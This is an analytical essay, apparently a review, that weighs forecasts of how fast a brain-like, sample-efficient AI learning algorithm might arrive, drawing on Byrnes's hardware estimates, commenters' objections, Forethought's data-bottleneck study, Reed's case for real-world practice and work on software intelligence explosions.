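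Byrnes says that training on a single gaming chip might take many months, an estimate that depends on a good part of the hundredfold saving. He expects researchers to use more hardware, perhaps ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Ten H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do 2 × 10²² operations in a little over three weeks, close to his guess of a couple of weeks.

Whether a small group could afford the chips matters more than exactly how many it would need. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations would cost about $13,000.

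Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines gives a much higher figure. Her calculation, the "lifetime anchor", uses 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or 10²⁴ in total. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected an artificial learner to be less efficient than a brain. At the same price, the resulting 10²⁷ operations would cost about $670 million, which only a large company or a government could easily pay. Byrnes replies that the thousandfold penalty is double counting, because the conversion from neurons to computer operations already allows for the difference between them.

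Cotra gave this approach a weight of only 5 per cent because, if 10²⁴ operations were enough, companies could have afforded to train such an AI years earlier, and they had not done it. Byrnes answers that companies can't train such an AI, however much they spend, until somebody discovers the algorithm. This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast depend on when that discovery happens, which we can't predict from the price of chips.

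Byrnes's estimate also doesn't quite fit the scenario he uses it for. His 75 per cent refers to the hardware needed three years after researchers widely know how to build a human-level AI, and the first one could need far more. He thinks that if his estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers missed some important principle that the brain uses and made up for it with scale. In that case, human-level AI would be discovered in a large data centre before there was a version that could run in a basement.

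### Why would so little research remain?

Byrnes contrasts his very low estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which the same progress takes millions of person-years of research, much of it done by automated researchers.

Byrnes's main argument is a comparison between the new learner and AlphaZero. A language model starts out with much of what people know because it imitates their writing. AlphaZero started from random play, and most of the difficulty was getting it to the level of a skilled human. Making it much stronger than any human then took very little extra research. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would develop the same way. People would take it seriously only once it did intellectual work that language models cannot do, and by then its designers would have solved nearly every hard problem.

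They could then improve it in ways that are impossible with a human brain, by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster, copying it, and combining what the copies had learned. Neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers on details of the brain. Byrnes expects these to become useful once somebody understands the overall design, because researchers who got stuck could then look up what the brain does.

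The comparison with AlphaZero is weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero could play millions of games in a perfect simulator that scored each one. Nobody has such a simulator for running a company or doing biology, so an AI might pass human level in some fields and then have to wait for experimental results or customers' responses. Byrnes thinks such an AI could learn mostly from videos, books and virtual worlds, as a teenager learns much of what she needs for driving before her first lesson. But those sources may be much better for reaching human level than for exceeding it.

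Byrnes also argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one.

### A weak version first

A commenter named Ryan suggests that efficiency would be the bottleneck. He expects researchers to first find an incomplete version of the algorithm, one that needs perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. Companies would run it in the data centres they had already built for language models, and might combine it with those models. Somebody with a much larger cluster would have automated big parts of AI research over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The new method might speed up progress, but people would have warning.

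Ryan also points to the history of chess and go, where programs took many years to pass from weak human play to superhuman play and got quite far by imitating people and using human rules of thumb. He estimates that ten times as much computation raised AlphaZero's play by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human go players. To climb 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player to well above the best human, it would have needed roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects slower progress when AIs reach the level of top human experts, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

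Another commenter adds an argument from evolution, which works by small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm has, say, 20 important parts, each must have helped some animal before the later ones existed. Researchers who found half of them should therefore have something that works, perhaps an AI as able as an unskilled worker or one that is very expensive to run. A third commenter replies that researchers may find the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through simpler machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

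Byrnes accepts that weak versions of the algorithm will come first, but he doubts that anyone will notice them, because language models will already be better at everything they can do. He also doubts that combining them with language models would help. By analogy, Alice would probably learn less by automatically repeating whatever Bob said in a given situation than by asking him what he meant. He compares language models to the go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well using methods that could never have beaten the best people. Ryan points out that this comparison implies that language models will already do a large share of human work before the new method overtakes them, which is very different from a superintelligence arriving in a world like today's.

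Ryan has the stronger argument here. Byrnes asked for a bottleneck, and Ryan named one that Byrnes had listed in 2023 as the most likely flaw in his hardware estimate. Byrnes wrote in a later post, and noted in July 2026, that language models went through a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and computation, so a brain-like AI would not need a similar series. That may be right, but nobody can check it until a brain-like algorithm exists. A reader who liked other parts of the post complained that only Byrnes's intuition supports its claim that such an AI would arrive suddenly from a small group.

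But Byrnes is right that as language models improve, a new method has to do more to attract attention. A method that would have amazed people in 2019 might now go unnoticed. Even if researchers improved it gradually, outsiders might not hear of it until late in its development.

### Learning the job or building the training data

Byrnes and a commenter also disagreed about whether it matters how an AI acquires a skill. Byrnes's example is an AI that has to run a restaurant. People who expect language models to succeed typically suggest collecting emails and files from many successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for practice, but no human owner learns the job in either of these ways.

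Byrnes added that gathering such data is often slow or expensive, and impossible if the data do not exist. He granted that the difference would hardly matter if AIs could always gather the data as quickly and cheaply as people learn.

The commenter answered that the difference is real but will probably have little effect on the speed of takeoff. If AIs can collect the data and build the simulations themselves, they still end up with an AI that can run a restaurant. People might also prepare training material for themselves if one person could learn a job and then share the skill with a million copies. The disagreement therefore depends on how many jobs are like running a restaurant, which thousands of people have left records of doing, and how many are like starting a kind of business that nobody has run before.

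### Does learning from less data take more computation?

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* gives another argument against premise 3. Most known ways to learn from less data use more computation. If that is true in general, an AI that learns as people do will need large data centres, and governments could still control the technology by tracking chips. The argument is less certain when it comes to running such an AI. A trained version might fit on a gaming chip, but it probably couldn't improve itself much there.

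He also doubts that the brain's learning rule would help. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. The brain almost certainly does something else, since backpropagation requires more coordination than neurons seem to have. Researchers have designed several rules that neurons could follow, but none outperforms backpropagation on the chips used for AI. This would make sense if the brain's rule is a way to cope with slow, noisy cells rather than a better way to learn. But these rules may be poor guesses at the one the brain uses.

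Byrnes replied in the comments that he expects such an AI to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than because the AI would learn from little data. The brain does learn from little data, and if his estimate is right, it does so with about as much computation as a gaming chip provides, which would make it an exception to the trade-off. The essay surveys known methods, and its author admits that he may lack the imagination to see others.

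Their estimates of memory differ even more than their estimates of computation. The essay treats each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses as one parameter. At 4 bits each, these would fill 75,000 GB, 750 times as much as Byrnes's revised limit. Byrnes thinks the brain uses many synapses to store the same information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, while an artificial network can learn this once and apply it to the whole image.

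This is plausible, but Byrnes later noticed that a learner seems to benefit from having much more capacity than it finally uses, because it can keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses until the evidence supports a few, then discard the rest. That would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and compressing it than by training a small one. It also makes it less likely that a gaming chip would be enough for training, even if the finished AI fitted on it.

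### Who is looking for it?

Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who test new ideas on toy problems and publish results openly. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and computer simulations based on them have no practical use. According to Byrnes, people have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem.

He compares it with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof could be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. He admits that people rarely make a sudden breakthrough of great commercial value that they could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but neither had many well-funded companies searching for it first.

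Some companies are searching too, including Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever has not disclosed his ideas about the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is close to finding it.

Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how soon anyone will succeed. One argued that if language models stall, there is no strong reason to expect a much better method within ten years, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm. Another replied that past failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers could not previously run many experiments that each use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and now they can. But this reader also thought that such reasons alone should not raise the probability of success within ten years above about 25 per cent.

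### Opposite lessons from the same gap

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that today's AI lacks something fundamental and that nobody knows how to supply it. Bouchard concludes that AGI is far away and the danger is not urgent, but Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence could arrive with almost no warning, and that people need to work out how to make it safe before anyone finds the algorithm.

They disagree partly about dates. Bouchard nearly rules out AGI by the end of 2032, while Byrnes's range begins in 2030. Byrnes points out that language models went from not existing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and that a new method would not have to wait, as language models did, for data centres or trained engineers. But he thinks the exact date makes little difference to what people should do now, since governments plan 25 years ahead for climate change and individuals do the same for retirement.

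They also disagree about what counts as a warning. Bouchard treats the lack of any promising prototype as a sign that AGI is far off. If Byrnes is right that the method will look useless until two years or less before superintelligence, today's lack of a prototype is no evidence about what will happen more than two years from now. The lack is much better evidence that this kind of AI is still some years away if Ryan is right that weak versions will attract notice and improve gradually.

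Their advice to governments differs for the same reason. If a new method needs enormous computers at first, officials could watch the data centres and act when they see progress. Byrnes has little hope for this, because ten ordinary data-centre chips are almost impossible to track. He also worries that campaigns against language models will help the researchers he fears most, who are trying to replace those models and can present their work as the safer alternative.

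## Automated research finds the algorithm in a data centre

AI companies hope that their own models will find the algorithm. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from little data. He leaves open whether models that learn slowly could do this. Forethought argues in its September 2026 study that they probably could, and that it would then take only months to gather the data for most jobs. The study's author is very probably Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, who makes the same case in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

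Reed (2026) had argued the opposite in May in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but thinks a data centre cut off from the economy could not produce a system that is good at everything else.

### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

Forethought expects AI to progress in three phases. First, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre whose supply of chips hardly grows. Finally, AI is deployed broadly and learns thousands of particular jobs from data about them. The new learning algorithm should appear during the explosion, so that by the final phase AI needs no more data to learn each job than a person would.

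A lack of data could delay any of these phases, and it can take three forms. The examples here are invented.

| Shortage | What is missing | Example for a model learning bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the developer already has | Another million ordinary invoices |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's accounts instead of a trainee's |
| Coverage | Data on skills that the training data leave out | Recordings of a clerk settling a dispute with a supplier |

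Forethought thinks gaps in what models are trained on might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of researchers deciding which experiments are worth running. Because reinforcement learning still seems to help mainly with the tasks a model has practised, companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the research.

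The explosion begins at about what Forethought calls AI-human parity, when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. People and AI systems have different strengths, so together they might do ten times as much useful thinking as the people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computation for the rest, software would then improve about three times as fast (10^0.5).

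From then on, Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Improving the data's quality is harder. Developers currently do this mostly by drawing on experts' knowledge, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better demonstrations than anyone has written, either by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

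### The paradigm tax

Coverage becomes a problem again when AI starts to make discoveries. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new method. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". An AI that matches human researchers on existing methods might therefore fall behind them when working with its own inventions.

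The company could add the AI's own paper to the next model's training data, but the model would learn much less from it than a person would, because a model needs to see a concept used in many different settings. The company would have to generate many varied examples or improve the way its models learn. It could avoid this extra work by ignoring promising new methods, but that would slow progress too.

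The automated researchers would therefore already need the efficient learning they are looking for. A reader of the study suggested that the explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because judging which ideas are promising in a changing field requires learning from few examples. Forethought expects AI to reach parity, and the explosion to begin, before AI learns that efficiently. People would still do the parts of research for which there is little data. Without people, AI systems could make up for their less efficient learning with constant testing and enormous amounts of thinking.

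Kirgis and colleagues had agents write two papers, and the agents dropped sensible ideas after weak tests, which supports the reader's view. But models' judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at making research decisions, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. These were single decisions, however, and a researcher developing a new method has to make a long series of them with no examples to follow.

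### Why a delay need not prevent acceleration

Forethought expects data shortages to slow the explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes every step take 50 per cent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

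The argument holds even if the handicap differs somewhat between steps. In this example, the later step would have to take over six times as long as planned to become slower than the earlier one. But the example assumes an explosion that is already accelerating, with the time per step falling from 4 months to 1. It shows that a lack of data would probably not undo this acceleration, but the acceleration itself needs separate support.

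Forethought also accepts that a lack of computation could prevent the explosion. Some improvements to AI software work better, or only work at all, in models trained with more computation. If software would improve half as fast without growth in computation, AI progress might not accelerate at all.

### Can research feed on itself?

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that AI research could speed itself up fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses newer figures to examine whether this feedback could keep progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same.

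More efficient training produces a more capable model, which makes researchers more productive, and they then find further gains in efficiency. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows this cycle. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both training efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. If so, research effort has to rise by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency to keep progress at the same speed.

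They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. To get 1 per cent more research effort out of that, each whole point must raise research productivity by

1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%.

The recent figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. This implies that each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such help and research also needs computation, which a better model does not supply.

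But the 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would then be about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. If holding computation fixed halved the return to research, as Forethought fears it might, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 31 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

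In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is consistent with a strengthening feedback loop, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff.

Automated research could find the algorithm even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If people alone would need another ten years, AI that tripled the speed of their search, and never improved on that, would cut the time to a little over three years. Whether AI can speed up this particular search matters more than whether the feedback sustains itself.

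There is reason to doubt that automated research can find the algorithm in a data centre. Suppose that two parts of training each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever it can test with little computation and progress then stalls on the rest. Testing whether a model runs faster takes little computation, but testing a new architecture may require large training runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches.

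A way to learn from little data seems like one of the harder discoveries to make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research agents may get better at raising test scores while remaining weak at breakthroughs of this sort. They add that an agent trying to raise a test score might still find an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates a model's weights while the model is in use.

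Automated research may be more likely to find the algorithm than it seems, because researchers can score sample efficiency directly, as they do in BabyLM and ARC-AGI-3. A data centre could run thousands of small contests like these, with AI systems designing the learning algorithms that compete. The main difficulty would be finding out whether the winning algorithm could also learn other human tasks, such as bookkeeping.

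### Reed's case for practice

Reed warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, but he sets out his argument in clear steps:

1. Nobody becomes good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency would not solve this, because in most cases the data do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data would not solve it either.
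5. The data will therefore become available only as people use AI throughout the economy.

His evidence for the need to practise is how companies train models now. At Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks, an engineer spends a week on a single known failure in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, developers would not need to fix weaknesses one at a time.

Reed explains what data are missing by distinguishing writing about a task from a record of someone doing it. A program on GitHub is the programmer's actual work, whereas a biography of a president only describes what the president did, and a model could predict every word of it without becoming able to win an election. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to today's level at programming would have taken tens of billions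 of hours of human work. He thinks most other tasks are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

He argues that simulation would not help, because AI systems in a data centre could not tell whether they were really improving at a task they did not yet understand. He adds that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

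Reed's other reason is that some information does not exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they have the chance to buy it, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He associates this idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

The argument describes today's models well, but the step about sample efficiency does not follow. A clerk who joins a firm also starts with no data about its suppliers. Because she learns quickly, a few weeks' worth is enough. An AI that learned as she does would still have to go into the office, as Reed says, but it might not need long there to learn the job.

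### Do learning algorithms carry over to new fields?

Forethought expects the learning algorithm behind a model trained for AI research to work for accounting too, though it does not expect the model itself to know how to keep accounts. It cites AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain as evidence.

AlphaZero is the weakest of these examples because its method transferred only between board games with fixed rules and a perfect simulator, and an office has neither.

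The Transformer carried over much further, to fields that have little in common with text. But it is only a network architecture. Engineers still had to choose each new network's inputs and what it would learn to predict, and they trained it on large amounts of data in each field. Its success shows that a method can spread widely when it has plenty of data to learn from. A method that learns from little data has to rely more on its prior, which may suit only some fields, so it may not spread as easily.

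The brain is our only example of a system that learns from little data, and it can learn tasks that evolution never prepared it for. But evolution tested brains on real food, weather and rivals, whereas the automated researchers would test algorithms mostly on virtual tasks. People have also adapted their languages and bookkeeping to suit the brain, and nobody will have done that for a new algorithm.

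Forethought also chose its examples after they had succeeded. Even if someone had picked three algorithms at random and all three had carried over to new fields, the true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate all three would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Picking famous algorithms makes the evidence even weaker, since the Transformer is famous largely because it worked in so many fields. A fairer test would list the algorithms first, try each in new fields and count the failures.

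Some of the fastest learners that researchers have built, such as the theory-based game programs and CompressARC, are rather specialised. Forethought limits its claim to algorithms that do not look highly specialised, but an algorithm may contain assumptions that suit virtual tasks and that nobody has noticed.

### Testing an algorithm without the real job

Forethought replies that AI companies would be in a much better position than evolution, because they could search for algorithms that carry over to new tasks. They would develop an algorithm on, say, programming and mathematics, then test how quickly it learned other digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software. They would also try it on a few real-world tasks, and repeat this until they found an algorithm that worked on all of them.

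Repeating the process creates the kind of problem Reed describes. Suppose researchers try 1,000 algorithms on the same 20 test tasks, and each algorithm has an even chance of learning each task quickly. There is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one algorithm will succeed on 17 or more tasks by luck. On new tasks it would succeed only half the time. The researchers can avoid this by keeping some tasks aside for a final test. AI systems could write many such tasks, although these would tend to resemble what the systems already understand.

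Reed doubts that automated researchers could judge which of two continual-learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems, which he points out evolution had. He is right that success in a virtual office is weak evidence of success in a real one until somebody has compared the two. But a comparison takes much less data than training does, and AI companies could make it in their own offices, where they employ accountants, lawyers and salespeople. Reed acknowledges that Anthropic already benefits from using its own models for programming and for some marketing and legal work.

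A company could choose ten very different jobs in advance and give the algorithm a few weeks of records from each. If the algorithm learned all ten, the company could be 95 per cent confident that it would learn at least 74 per cent of similar jobs, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This would be far better evidence than three famous successes, and the test would require hardly any deployment. The test would not cover jobs unlike those at an AI company, such as nursing or farming, so somebody would have to test the algorithm on those too.

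### How long would it take to gather the data?

An invented example shows how much depends on the algorithm. Suppose that the economy contains 20,000 tasks, that demonstrating any of them takes an hour and that people work 2,000 hours a year. At a million demonstrations per task, people would have to work

20,000 × 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 10 million worker-years.

At 100 demonstrations per task, they would need only

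20,000 × 100 / 2,000 = 1,000 worker-years.

The smaller job would take 12,000 people a month and, at $50 an hour, cost $100 million in wages. The larger one would take a million people ten years and cost $1 trillion at the same rate. According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so they could easily pay for the smaller job but not the larger one.

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give an AI over 300 years of experience of the job. A clerk needs at most a year or two to learn the job, so the plan would work even for an algorithm that needed a hundred times as much experience. Such an algorithm is a much easier target than one with human-level sample efficiency. But covering a thousand occupations at once would require a million people, which would take a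 lot of organising.

Reed expects such a project to take much longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, an AI company would first need months of recordings. Its first attempt would fail, and its engineers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks delays like these would add up to several years.

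Peter McIntyre, the head of Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI developers, also told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. The learner Forethought describes would not have this limitation, because it could use the same messy experience as an apprentice. But an apprentice can also ask why someone did something, and a recording seldom includes the reason. The AI would probably have to work beside people for a while and ask questions, and to learn what only one employee knows, it would have to follow that employee.

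### Companies that keep their data to themselves

Many companies would not want an AI developer to learn their business from their data and then sell what it learned to competitors. Forethought thinks the developer could usually offer a company more than the data are worth to it, because the developer can use them throughout the economy. Forethought also gives an example in which such a deal fails.

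Three firms in the sandwich industry supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third firm takes $4 of this because it has the one thing the AI cannot replace. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they made before, so no two firms want to sell without the third. An agreement among all three would also be unstable, because however they divide the $9, at least one firm gets no more than $3 and could make $4 by holding out.

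Forethought is not sure how realistic this is. It expects many companies to instead have the developer train a separate AI on each company's data, for that company's use only. This protects the company's secrets, but the AI learns more slowly than it would from a whole industry's pooled data. Employees might also resist training their replacements. Forethought thinks competition would overcome most of this reluctance once one firm in an industry had automated its work, which is partly why it guesses a year for competitive industries. The guess would not apply to hospitals, schools or government offices, which can refuse for much longer without going out of business.

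### Waiting for results

The calculation with 20,000 tasks assumes that a demonstration is complete after an hour, but some tasks take much longer to show a result. When a firm decides which customers may pay on credit, it finds out a year later whether they paid. An AI learning this task has to wait that year whether it needs 100 examples or a million, provided the firm has enough customers to make all the decisions on the same day, and hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait.

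If the AI has to change its policy after seeing the results and then try again, five rounds take five years. For tasks like this, the waiting time is roughly

number of rounds × time until each result.

A better learning algorithm can reduce the number of rounds by getting more out of each one, but it cannot make customers pay sooner.

Old records can shorten the wait. A firm with ten years of accounts knows which of its customers paid, but not whether the customers it refused would have paid, so the records may not show whether a more generous policy would work. The AI can also learn from the credit manager, who has already seen the results of thousands of decisions. It could therefore match her fairly soon but still need years to become much better than she is.

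Some results take far longer. Transformer gives the example that an AI might need to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. It reports that both sides mostly accept such delays. They disagree about whether the world could, even so, begin to change within months of automated AI research, or only after about five to twenty years.

Many jobs include some tasks that show results quickly and others that show them slowly. A clerk learns within a day or two that she has filed an invoice wrongly, but she may need a year to find out whether a new supplier is reliable. An AI that learned as fast as she does could take over the invoices within weeks, but it would have to ask her about the suppliers or wait to see how reliable they are.
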